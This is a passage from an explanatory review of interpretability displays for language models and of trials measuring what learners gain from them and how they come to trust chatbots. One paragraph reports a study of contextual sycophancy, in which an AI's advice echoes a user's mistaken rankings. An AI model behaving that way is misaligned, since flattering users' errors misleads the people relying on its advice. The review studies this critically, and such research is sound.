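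Four heads from one model are too few to show how often narrow tasks mislead, and Luger and colleagues picked some of them because they were easy to study. Defenders of single-prompt displays could also fairly say that a teacher explaining one sentence doesn't need an account of everything a head does. The problem arises when a page gives a head or a feature a general name based on that one sentence.

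Visitors to Neuronpedia can now look at heads this way without installing anything. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced pages there for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*. Luger and colleagues tested their guess about the odd one out by typing new sentences into a box, but the code they released doesn't include that box. A developer who installs the code for a class would need to add it.

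### What colours and cut-offs add

A display that passes every test described so far can still mislead readers through its design. This happens most often with colour, because the designer has to choose which number gets the darkest shade.

Suppose two heads have the following invented weights at "John", the fourth token of the Mary prompt. One version of the page colours the raw weights. Another leaves out the first token, because it is often a sink, and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

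| | "When" | "Mary" | "and" | "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, raw weights | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Head A, without the first token | – | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Head B, raw weights | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Head B, without the first token | – | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the raw version, head A appears to attend only to "When" and head B mostly to "Mary". After rescaling, both heads appear to attend equally to "Mary", although head B gives it nine times as much weight. The raw colours make a sink look important, and the rescaled ones hide that head A may be doing almost nothing. A page that rescales the weights should therefore show the share it left out, which here is 90% for head A and 10% for head B.

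The causal mask also distorts the display. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight is always 1 and its cell always gets the darkest colour. Equal weights would be 0.5 each in the second row but only about 0.07 in the fourteenth, so the top of the triangle tends to look darker even when a head weights all the available tokens equally. Dividing each weight by the equal share for its row corrects this. A weight of 0.21 in the fourteenth row then becomes about 3, and a weight of 0.5 in the second row becomes 1.

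By default, HeadVis colours each token by the largest weight that token gives to any token it can attend to. Pressing a key switches to the largest weight each token receives. A word that spreads its own weight evenly but receives a lot from a later word looks pale in the first view and dark in the second. Letting visitors switch views is probably the easiest way to teach them that the colours depend on the choice of which weight to show.

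In a grid of words, the text can distract from the colours. Readers notice words before shades, and a word with a probability of 0.02 takes up as much space as one with 0.9. The purple that PatchLens uses to mark changed cells after a patch has a similar limit, because it shows that a state changed but not by how much.

A cut-off can make a small change look sudden. If a list shows only the top ten words, a word that moves from eleventh to tenth place suddenly appears, although its probability may have risen only from 0.0099 to 0.0101. When the list at "um" in the Colosseum example leaves out the last layer's prediction, readers can't tell whether that token ranked eleventh or ten-thousandth. Showing the total probability of the listed words would help, because ten words that add up to 95% deserve more confidence than ten that add up to 15%.

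Skipping layers has the same effect. Lincroft and colleagues' tool lets visitors show only every second layer and folds the others into a coloured band. A word that climbed steadily from one layer to the next may then seem to jump.

### What depth and movement add

In a 3D view with perspective, a block twice as far away looks half as wide and covers a quarter of the area. Nearby blocks can also hide the ones behind them. These effects do little harm in Bycroft's tour of a tiny model, where the blocks mainly show how many numbers each part contains. They are more likely to mislead in a 3D plot of attention weights, where visitors compare sizes and shades. In Parhar's plot, visitors can partly correct for them by rotating the view and reading the exact weight of any cell.

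By contrast, flattening many numbers onto a screen can hide differences. A plot that keeps only the first two numbers of (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 9) puts both at the same spot. HeadVis plots activations along the directions in which they vary most, and its plots of the line-length head showed three clear groups. But Luger and colleagues treat such plots only as a source of ideas. Groups can look separate along directions that have no effect on the attention score, and groups that differ in directions the plot leaves out can look like one cloud, as may have happened with the head that repeats relevant content.

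If a page shows every token passing through the layers again after each click, the new token appears to change GPT-2's states for the earlier tokens, although those states stay the same. A more accurate animation would keep the rows for earlier tokens still and draw only the new token's row, with lines to the stored keys and values it uses.

Animation within one run can also mislead. The model processes all fourteen positions of the Mary prompt in parallel, one layer at a time, but lighting up the words from left to right suggests that it reads them one after another, as a person would.

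Slow playback is harder to avoid, because nobody could follow the computation at its real speed. A small Llama model reached 52 tokens a second in Chrome, or about 19 milliseconds per token. An animation that takes five seconds per token is about 260 times slower, which makes a word that changes from "Rome" to "Paris" between layers look like someone changing their mind.

Uneven speed would be worse, because a pause before a difficult word would suggest that the word needed more computation. GPT-2 small uses the same twelve layers to predict a comma as to predict "Mary". On pages that use a server, a real pause may only mean that the network was slow or that other visitors were waiting. A button that moves the display forward one layer at a time avoids most of this confusion, because the visitor sets the pace.

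## What learners gain, as measured in trials

Visitors may learn nothing from a display even if it shows the model accurately. To find out whether people learn, researchers randomly assign them to different materials and then give everyone the same test. Several teams have done this with interactive pages about AI, most of which they had built themselves.

### Interactive pages against reading and watching

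Cho and colleagues recruited people online who wanted to learn how generative AI works and said they didn't yet understand it. They assigned each person to *Transformer Explainer*, a popular illustrated blog post about GPT-2, or a video series by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. They cut irrelevant parts of the blog post and videos so that each option could be completed in about 30 minutes. Participants studied for up to 45 minutes, then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions. The questions covered, for example, what queries, keys and values do, why a model uses several attention heads, and how temperature affects the text.

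The 30 people who used the tool answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, or about 5.1 out of 7. Both other groups did worse, with a p-value of 0.021 for each comparison. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the materials were equally good. Cho and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only gaps in the tool's favour. Two-sided tests would roughly double the value to about 0.04, still under the usual threshold of 0.05.

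The article's text doesn't state how far behind the other groups were, because their averages appear only in a chart. A teacher can't judge the size of the gap from the p-value alone, since a p-value also depends on the number of participants.

The tool's advantage varied by topic. Its users did better than the video group on the overall architecture (p = 0.026) and better than the blog group on how the program picks a token (p = 0.011). On attention, the comparison with each group just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Their accuracy was relatively low on the feed-forward step, the one topic with no interactive elements of its own. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that interaction helps people learn. That may be right, but the feed-forward question could also have been harder.

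A bigger concern is that exclusions may have skewed the comparison between groups. The team excluded 38 of the 128 participants, mainly for paying little attention. To stay in, participants had to answer at least two of three simple questions about their assigned material correctly and spend more than five minutes on it. Each material had its own questions, so one check may have been stricter than another. Suppose two materials are equally good, and in each group of 40 people, 30 score 5 and 10 score 3. Both groups average 4.5. If the check for one material removes all ten low scorers and the other check removes no one, the first group's average rises to 5, and its material looks better by half a question. Cho and colleagues don't report how many of the 38 came from each group.

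In an earlier study, the team gave 145 people both the tool and a blog post, and 74% preferred the tool. This preference doesn't show that people learn more from it. Some participants wanted more guidance at the start, so the team added a text card that leads visitors through the page. Participants in the later trial rated that card the most helpful feature. The quiz result therefore applies to the diagram and the card together, and the diagram alone might do less well.

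Gao and colleagues, who built TransforLearn, also compared it with a blog tutorial. According to Lincroft and colleagues, TransforLearn's users answered most of the conceptual questions more accurately than the blog's readers, and answered several significantly faster. But TransforLearn explains a translation model with an encoder and a decoder, so these results may not apply to pages about models such as GPT-2.

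### Scores that changed without any teaching

Unlike the trials above, *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) included a group that got no lesson. The experiment assigned each of 605 adults in the United States one of four topics: diversity, fairness, the assumptions built into datasets, or language models. For each topic, about 50 people used an interactive page from Google, about 50 read the same explanations as a PDF, and about 50 got no lesson.

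Everyone answered two multiple-choice questions before the lesson and new ones on the same topic afterwards. The questions described situations based on real incidents, such as an Amazon recruiting tool that ranked women lower. Learners had to identify the main problem in one question and choose suitable remedies in the other.

Users of the interactive pages raised their scores significantly on every topic except language models. Some of these gains look much smaller when compared with the group that had no tutorial. In this table, 1 is a perfect score.

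| Score | Interactive page | No tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets, overall | 0.53 to 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.58 |
| Diversity, overall | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.71 |
| Diversity, choosing remedies | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.69 to 0.72 |

On datasets, people who used the page gained 0.14 and people who were taught nothing gained 0.12, perhaps because the second set of questions was easier or because practice helped. If so, the page itself contributed about 0.02. On diversity, it would have contributed 0.04 overall but a substantial 0.18 on choosing remedies.

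Learners sometimes gained at least as much from the PDF as from the interactive page. On spotting the problem with a dataset, the PDF group's scores rose from 0.37 to 0.70, while the interactive group's rose from 0.46 to 0.65. The interactive group gained more on choosing remedies for fairness problems, where its scores rose from 0.61 to 0.78, compared with 0.61 to 0.65 for the PDF group.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the groups' final scores across all topics, adjusting for their earlier scores. The PDF group scored 0.01 lower than the interactive group, and the group without a tutorial scored 0.04 lower than the interactive group. Neither difference was statistically significant. They claim in their abstract that the interactive pages "effectively enhance AI literacy", based mostly on changes within the interactive group. But people without a tutorial improved too, so those changes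 don't show that the pages caused the improvement.

Scores on language models fell in all three groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because they are probabilistic and less intuitive. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that the problem may be how the page represented the model. The page lets visitors hide a word in a sentence, read the model's guesses, and see how the guesses change when they edit the surrounding words, but it doesn't show the model's intermediate states.

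Neither a difficult lesson nor a misread representation can explain the drop among people who saw no tutorial. The most likely reason is that the second set of questions was harder. Giving half the participants the two sets in reverse order would have tested this. The comparison across groups combined all four topics, so it can't show whether the language-model page made the drop smaller or larger. The result is therefore weak evidence that interactive pages fail to teach people about language models.

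### Architecture against intermediate states

Only one trial has compared two of the approaches in this reference. Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned people with no formal background in AI to either PatchLens with a guided lesson or *Transformer Explainer*. They analysed results from 61 people, 32 with PatchLens and 29 with *Transformer Explainer*. Each session took about an hour, and the test had thirteen questions with four options each.

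PatchLens users answered 7.44 questions correctly on average, and *Transformer Explainer* users answered 8.66, or 1.22 more. The true difference could reasonably be anywhere from a 2.78-question lead for *Transformer Explainer* to a 0.34-question lead for PatchLens (95% interval).

The trial was too small to estimate the difference between the tools precisely. With 61 people, the true difference would have to be about 2.20 questions for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Lincroft and colleagues are therefore right not to claim that one tool is better or that the two are equal, although the trial does make a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely.

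They also checked how much the estimate depends on their choices.

| Analysis | PatchLens minus *Transformer Explainer* |
|---|---|
| Main result | −1.22 |
| Without a question that relies on the word "weights" | −0.91 |
| With six excluded people put back | −0.54 |
| Adjusted for two differences between the groups | −1.28 |

The question about weights is what changes inside a model when a user adds three labelled film reviews to a prompt. The correct answer is that the model's weights don't change. *Transformer Explainer* uses the word "weights", but the PatchLens lesson teaches the same idea through examples without using the word, so someone could understand the idea and still get the question wrong. This question accounts for about a quarter of the gap.

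The exclusions matter even more. Four of the six excluded people repeatedly changed their answers about their AI background until they qualified for the study. They may have known more than they admitted, so excluding them seems reasonable. But three of those four had used PatchLens, and an average that shifts this much because of six people is not a firm basis for choosing a tool.

The groups also differed by chance at the start. The *Transformer Explainer* group was more interested in learning about AI, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, while the PatchLens group used generative AI somewhat more often and had seen more about it in the media. Greater interest could have helped the *Transformer Explainer* group learn more, but adjusting for the imbalance barely changed the gap in results, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

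### What the thirteen questions left out

Lincroft and colleagues limited the test to what either tool could teach. Its questions cover, for example, whether a chatbot writes a reply one token at a time, how a "memory" feature gets past conversations to the model, and why a model can say something false. Another question covers what it means when a model writes that it is "99% sure" that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin (the "99%" is generated text like the rest of the sentence).

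This knowledge is useful to anyone who uses a chatbot, but the trial's questions don't cover attention, temperature, what a layer does, how to read a cell in the grid, or what to conclude when a copied state changes "Rome" to "Paris". So the trial doesn't show whether PatchLens teaches people to distinguish what a state contains from what the model uses, which was a main reason for building the tool.

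The trial also can't show how much anyone learned, because participants took the test only after using a tool. PatchLens users got 57% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But 52 of the 61 participants already used generative AI at least several times a week, and many may have known some of the answers beforehand. Lincroft and colleagues left out a pretest to save time and to avoid hinting at what the lesson would cover. The quiz by Cho and colleagues has the same limitation. Random assignment in both trials allows a comparison between the groups, but not an estimate of how much people learned from each tool.

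### How well learners judge their own understanding

Several results suggest that learners' sense of having understood is a poor guide to how much they know. In the trial by Cho and colleagues, people who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as people who used the tool, but got fewer answers right. One video viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5, then admitted they couldn't remember the details for the quiz. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can make people feel they understand something they can't recall later.

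PatchLens may have a milder version of this problem. After the test, participants rated how well they could explain each of nine ideas, on a scale from 1 to 5. PatchLens users averaged 3.45 and *Transformer Explainer* users 3.30. The two groups felt about equally capable, although PatchLens users scored 57% on the test and *Transformer Explainer* users scored 67%.

To put the ratings and scores on one chart, Lincroft and colleagues converted each rating x to (x − 1)/4, so 3.45 becomes 61% and 3.30 becomes about 58%. On this scale, PatchLens users rated themselves 4.8 percentage points above their accuracy on average, and *Transformer Explainer* users 10.5 points below theirs. These differences don't show that one group was overconfident and the other modest, because the conversion is arbitrary and a user who circles 3 isn't predicting a score of 50%. The safer conclusion is that the self-ratings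 would not have revealed the gap in test scores.

Within each group, people who rated themselves higher overall still tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. It's less clear whether people could tell which of the nine ideas they understood. Fifteen of the 61 gave all nine the same rating.

In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who used the page about language models rated their AI literacy higher afterwards (3.77 out of 5, up from 3.56), but their test scores fell. The ratings covered general statements about things the page doesn't teach, such as "I can operate AI applications in everyday life". If the second set of questions was harder, the lower scores don't mean that anyone knew less. Still, every trial that measured both self-ratings and test scores found some mismatch between them, so a teacher who wants to know whether a lesson worked should ask a few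 factual questions.

### What people did with the tools

PatchLens and *Transformer Explainer* differed most clearly in what people typed. Lincroft and colleagues found that 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, for a total of 78 such prompts. Only one of the 29 *Transformer Explainer* users did so, once. Nearly half of the *Transformer Explainer* users added to one of the tool's example texts, almost always its default sentence, and nine ran no prompt.

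PatchLens users often reused the form of a question from the lesson. One unit gives the model the text "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is" to show that it has access only to the prompt. One participant asked about their favourite kind of pet instead, and also asked for their mother's name, adding "I told you yesterday". Another wrote that their favourite colour was purple and then asked the model what it was. After a unit on patterns that contradict the facts, one participant wrote a prompt in which cats are made of small mice, to see what the model would say dogs are made of.

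Lincroft and colleagues conclude that people explore more when a tool has shown them what kind of question to ask. How people copied and adapted the examples supports this. But the two tools also differ in how much users are expected to do. The PatchLens lesson supplies eighteen prompts and suggests in each unit that learners try one of their own. Its grid stays empty until someone runs a prompt, whereas *Transformer Explainer* opens with a sentence already processed. PatchLens users may have explored more partly because the lesson suggested it.

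In this trial, the group that wrote more prompts scored lower on average. Zhao and colleagues found that most measures of activity on a page had little or no relation to how much people improved. One exception was the fairness page, where people who did more of the activities about spotting a problem tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.36). They tested so many correlations that a few would probably look significant by chance.

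### How hard the tools were to use

PatchLens users reported less mental effort than *Transformer Explainer* users, with median ratings of 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Across all possible pairs of one user from each group, the PatchLens user gave the lower rating more often than the higher one, by 38 percentage points (95% interval 12 to 61). The difference is therefore probably real, but a median of 7 is still high.

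Both tools also scored below 68 out of 100, a common benchmark, on a standard ten-question usability survey. PatchLens scored 59.1. Cho and colleagues had found *Transformer Explainer* significantly more usable than the blog and the video. These findings are compatible because a page can be easier to use than a long technical blog post and still be below average for software in general.

Participants also described what confused them and what they would improve. Lincroft and colleagues sorted the answers into categories and counted how many people in each group raised each problem.

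| Difficulty | PatchLens | *Transformer Explainer* |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or using a control | 34% | 10% |
| Jargon or assumed knowledge | 9% | 45% |
| Saying outright that they were confused | 6% | 34% |
| What rows, layers, cells or values mean | 38% | 24% |

They conclude that PatchLens users struggled with the interface and *Transformer Explainer* users with the material. The first three rows fit this conclusion well, but the last doesn't, because a person who can't tell what a grid cell means may be having trouble with the display or may not understand that a layer has an intermediate state. Not knowing what a cell means was the most common complaint about PatchLens, and it was more common there than with *Transformer Explainer*.

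The categories are also uncertain. Two researchers sorted all the answers independently, and their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then settled every difference by discussion. Lincroft and colleagues therefore treat the percentages as a description of what people chose to write about.

PatchLens probably drew fewer complaints about jargon because its lesson avoids most technical terms. This makes the hour-long lesson easier, but it may also leave learners less prepared to read anything else on the subject. None of these trials tested whether it does.

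### Adding a written explanation

If people have trouble interpreting a display, a tool could explain it to them in words. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application that does this. The user enters a prompt for OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and can study the result on three pages.

The attribution page shows a heatmap of how much each input token influenced each output token. The function vector page compares the user's prompt with kinds of task, such as summarising a text or naming a capital city. For each task, the developers ran many example prompts and averaged the model's final-layer states at the last token. The page then measures how closely the direction of the state for the user's prompt matches that of each average. The circuit page draws a graph of features, using a cross-layer transcoder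 like the one Ameisen and colleagues use for attribution graphs.

On each page, ELIA sends an image of the display and a summary of its main numbers to a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which explains the results in English or German. For the prompt "The capital of France is", for example, the heatmap gives "France" the highest score, the prompt matches tasks about capitals, and the graph has middle-layer features related to countries.

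The larger model can misread a display, so ELIA checks the model's explanations. The model first lists the claims in its explanation. Ordinary code then compares specific claims, such as which layer had the highest activation, with the recorded data. The model judges whether vaguer claims, such as "Early layers handle syntax", fit the data, under fixed rules meant to keep it from approving its own claims by default. The user sees which claims passed.

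Between 87% and 100% of the claims passed, depending on the display. This is reassuring about numerical claims, but less so where the model checks its own work. A pass also means only that the text agrees with the display, not that the display reflects what OLMo-2 relies on. The evidence for that is strongest for the feature graph. When Eidt and Feldhus removed the features and paths identified in the graph, the output probabilities changed much more than when random ones were removed.

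Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates, who used all three of its pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Novices got 95% right, students with some experience of language models 98%, and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus infer that the explanations helped novices catch up.

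The study can't support that conclusion. Almost everyone got almost everything right, so the questions may just have been easy. With only 18 people, the results also fit any correlation from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, including a strong advantage for experienced users. Nobody used the displays without the explanations, so the study can't show what the explanations contributed.

Students found the heatmap the hardest to use, giving it a median rating of 3 out of 5, and rated the other two pages significantly higher. The written explanation evidently didn't make up for how confusing the heatmap was.

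### Who ran the trials and when they tested people

The teams behind *Transformer Explainer*, PatchLens, TransforLearn and ELIA all tested their own tools. Developers know what their tool covers and may unintentionally write questions that suit it. Three instructors helped Cho and colleagues choose the learning objectives and review the quiz, but two of them also co-wrote the paper. Zhao and colleagues were more independent, although one of the four works at Google Research and the pages were Google's. This concern matters least for Lincroft and colleagues' comparison, because its average scores favoured the other team's tool.

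Cho and colleagues, Lincroft and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues all tested people right after the session. Some people in the video group said the material was hard to retain, and users of the interactive tools may forget it just as quickly. A second quiz a month later would take little effort and would give teachers much better evidence of whether the hour was worth it.

The participants in these three trials were also paid, knew that questions would follow, and spent longer with the material than a casual visitor might. The results are therefore a better guide to what a class with a set task would learn than to what people would learn if they came across one of these pages by themselves.

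### Which disagreements are real

*Transformer Explainer* beat a blog and a video in one trial and had no clear lead over PatchLens in another. These results don't conflict, because in the second trial both groups used an interactive tool and the quiz was about how chatbots behave, not about the parts of a transformer. PatchLens users would probably do badly on questions about queries and keys, which their lesson hardly mentions. A trial that gave both quizzes to both groups would show whether each tool mainly teaches its own subject.

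The trials also seem to disagree about whether prior knowledge matters. Cho and colleagues found no reliable effect of familiarity with AI or skill in mathematics, and Eidt and Feldhus found no significant effect of experience, but Zhao and colleagues call prior knowledge a strong predictor of later scores. Zhao and colleagues measured it with a test. Cho and colleagues asked people to rate themselves and admitted only those who gave low ratings, and an effect is hard to find among people who are so alike. The effect Zhao and colleagues found was also modest, since a score 0.5 higher before the lesson predicted one only 0.11 higher afterwards.

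The results of two trials may conflict on whether *Transformer Explainer* gets people to experiment. In the trial by Cho and colleagues, 26 of 30 users named interactivity as one of the most helpful features, and many mentioned entering their own text. In the trial by Lincroft and colleagues, only one of 29 wrote a prompt from scratch. The difference could partly be a matter of definition, because a person who adds a few words to the default sentence might call the result their own text. The two groups may also have behaved differently. Cho and colleagues report what people said about the feature but not what they typed, so a direct comparison isn't possible.

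## Whether seeing inside changes trust and use

Someone can do well on a quiz about language models and still accept a wrong answer from one. The trials of *Transformer Explainer* and PatchLens tested knowledge but included no task in which people had to decide whether to believe a chatbot.

The hope is that people who have seen the mechanism will rely on AI more sensibly, avoiding both over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, cite a study in which clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the AI's treatment recommendation as those who said they were extremely familiar. This is encouraging, but the study did not assign clinicians their level of familiarity,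 so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* also reports that people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

People may trust a vivid display more than they should because it looks like evidence. *VArify* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that even experts on knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, could over-trust wrong answers that came with helpful-looking visualisations. A display that lists a model's "thoughts" may also lead visitors to believe that the model has a mind.

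### Four minutes of reading

Puppart and Aru tested whether a short explanation of how ChatGPT works changes what people accept from it. They recruited final-year students from ten Estonian high schools and randomly assigned 19 of them to read a text explaining that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next token. The text also covered its limitations and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. Another 17 students read only a general introduction. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction.

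All the students then worked through eight maths puzzles written for grades 7 and 8, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. In one puzzle, four people are 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old, but ChatGPT's working gave one person's age as 6. Students decided whether to use each of ChatGPT's answers, and those who declined chose from four others.

| | Full text | Introduction only |
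|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right advice | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Right decisions about the advice, out of 8 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

The fall in accepted wrong advice could easily be due to chance. The group averages and spreads give a 95% interval for the change from about 27 percentage points lower to 13 points higher. The rise in rejected right advice is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.025).

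Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply put students off ChatGPT, because that should also have made them less likely to accept wrong advice. But acceptance of wrong advice did fall a little, and a trial with 36 students can't rule out that the text put them off. Students who read the full text accepted right advice only about 14 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with 25 points in the other group. This looks more like general suspicion than better judgement.

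Under-reliance is also hard to interpret in this design. The study counted students as rejecting a recommendation even when they declined it so they could solve the puzzle themselves. If ChatGPT had been right, the correct answer was missing from the four remaining options, so the student couldn't confirm it by working through the puzzle.

Doubting the advice was of limited use because the puzzles were hard. Across both groups, students rejected wrong advice 69 times but found the right answer in only 22 of those cases. Students who took longer to decide accepted less wrong advice (a correlation of −0.41) but also rejected more right advice (0.35). The full text didn't make students take longer to decide.

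### Two hours of practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) got better results from a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. The practice tasks were separate from the science problems used in the test.

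Two days later, each pupil solved six science problems with a chatbot. Every problem came with a suggested prompt, and the pupils didn't know that three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
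| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. They could rewrite a complete prompt without getting a worse result, whereas the other pupils tended to write worse final answers when they replaced one.

The workshop seems to have made pupils more selective, but the evidence is weak. Most of the difference was on incomplete prompts, but the effect there was not significantly larger than on complete ones (p = 0.228), so the workshop may also have made pupils a little more suspicious in general.

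The groups may not have been equal at the start, either. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable and had no measure of science ability. They also didn't test whether pupils checked facts against other sources.

The workshop changed pupils' behaviour far more than their stated attitudes. None of the six attitudes measured in a questionnaire, including trust, changed reliably after the workshop. The questionnaire scores had almost no correlation with the final scores (0.01).

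### Warnings and checking

A warning can change how readers respond to AI-generated text without explaining how the model works. In an online experiment with 208 Korean adults, reported in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance* (2025), a warning that AI can produce plausible but false statements made participants less likely to accept AI-generated misinformation (p = 0.001). The result doesn't show whether they checked the statements or just became more doubtful of everything they read.

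Doubt can also make decisions worse. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify geometric shapes with advice from an AI that became less accurate during the experiment. According to TRR 318, the research centre that hosts their project, urging participants to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to reduce it.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews studies of how people respond to AI errors. TechRepublic's article on the review, *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say*, lists four separate behaviours: doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully, and acting differently as a result. Most of the studies measured reliance, and few measured doubt or checking directly.

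In the experiment behind *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but over-reliance on the chatbot persisted. Some participants used the chatbot itself to check facts instead of comparing several sources.

### Why the lessons had different effects

The French workshop lasted nearly thirty times as long as the Estonian students' reading, and it included practice with a chatbot. Either difference could explain its better results, but length can't be the whole explanation, because Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated AI systems in earlier experiments.

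The tasks also required different amounts of knowledge. A student more or less has to solve a puzzle to tell whether ChatGPT's solution is right, but a pupil can notice that a prompt leaves something out, and ask a follow-up question, without knowing the answer. Practice may help most with this second kind of task. In the Korean experiment, participants would accept fewer false statements if they simply became more suspicious in general.

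Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied what happens when a user's mistakes enter a conversation with an AI. Teaching users AI literacy and prompting made the AI less likely to repeat their incorrect rankings, but their errors still affected its advice. They conclude that the AI system may also need to change.

Neither Puppart and Aru nor Clerc and colleagues describe showing learners a model's activations, so a lesson with a browser tool could work better or worse than theirs. The workshop is the more promising example to follow because it connected the explanation to decisions pupils make when they use a chatbot.

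### Trust in the display

Visitors also have to decide how far to trust the display itself, and experience with machine learning doesn't guarantee good judgement. Drawing on work with data scientists by Kaur and colleagues (2020), Lincroft and colleagues report that practitioners over-trust interpretability tools and apply the results beyond what the methods support. Schuff and colleagues found that lay readers of highlighted text tend to assume the highlighted parts caused the model's answer, even when the model didn't rely on them.

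Neither team tested the tools discussed here. The finding about highlights probably applies to attention displays, since they also mark some words more strongly than others. It is less clear whether it applies to a grid of words or a graph of features.

Lincroft and colleagues also report that explanations helped people trust a language model to the right degree in some studies but inflated their trust in others.

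Their own workshop with philosophy students suggests one reason results might vary. When asked about interpretability techniques, several students had no opinion or said they trusted the logit lens because of their conversations with the facilitators. Relying on the facilitators is sensible, but it means students might trust the same readout more if a persuasive teacher presented it than if a cautious one did.

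The workshop also offers some support for the hope. Some students became more confident in explaining how models produce text, while others, mainly those who had been the most confident at the start, became less so. One student with a computer science background reported understanding "a lot less" after seeing the readouts. Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drop as a correction, since the same students were making competent observations. If so, seeing inside a model can make people more aware of what they don't know.

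In the larger trial, participants rated whether they could explain why a model gave one response rather than another, both before and after using a tool. More people's ratings rose with PatchLens than with *Transformer Explainer*, but the result was inconclusive. The estimated odds ratio was 1.56, with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 4.30, which includes 1, or no difference. Higher ratings would not necessarily have meant better understanding, because self-ratings in this trial did not reliably indicate which group scored higher.

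### Thoughts, workspaces and minds

The names developers choose can matter as much as the picture. The Jacobian lens lists words that an internal state makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Anthropic's researchers searched for states that could influence what Claude would say if asked, even if it wasn't saying it at the time. In its public introduction, Anthropic compares these states to "consciously accessible thoughts", which people can usually put into words. The researchers call the result the J-space, after the Jacobian.

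Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global neuronal workspace, a theory in which information becomes conscious when many systems in the brain can use it at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory, describe "several points of close similarity" between the two. Their assessment isn't fully independent, because they wrote it during several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, and Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their questions.

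Press accounts made the comparison more vivid. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reported that Claude plans in "a separate area" and that the finding adds new material to the debate about machine consciousness. The J-space lies within the residual stream, so it isn't separate in the way a reader would probably imagine. The mental language was already in Anthropic's own post on X, which Axios quotes as describing Claude silently reasoning "in its head".

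The same thing happened with Anthropic's work on whether a model can notice a concept that researchers have added to its state. Anthropic called this ability "emergent introspective awareness" and said it doesn't mean the models are conscious. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* repeated the caveat but compared the phrase to the androids of *Westworld* becoming self-aware.

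Prompts can also introduce mental language. Mint describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five after being told to "introspect deeply" while doing so. If a readout from such a prompt contains words about thinking, they may reflect the instruction. A demonstration would need to compare that readout with one from a prompt without the instruction.

There is still a reasonable case for mental words. Hugging Face's *J-Space* says that the results resemble access consciousness, the philosopher Ned Block's term for information that is available for report, reasoning and flexible control. This claim is about what the information does, so researchers can test it by changing the model's state, as they did when they swapped one country for another. Avoiding mental words altogether can also mislead. A learner who hears that a model "just predicts the next word" may not expect it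 to identify a spider before giving the number of legs. Saying "the model works out which animal it is" conveys that step quickly.

Visitors can't tell how much of the ordinary meaning of a word like "thought" applies. The word usually implies that someone is having the thought, and Hugging Face notes that the results demonstrate neither subjective experience nor its absence. Part of the resemblance also comes from the method. Anthropic looked for states that the model could put into words, so it isn't surprising that the states it found have this property. The effects on multi-step reasoning are better evidence of a resemblance, because the method didn't select for them. And if a page calls every word in a readout a thought, a decoding error looks like a strange thought instead of a sign that the lens has failed.

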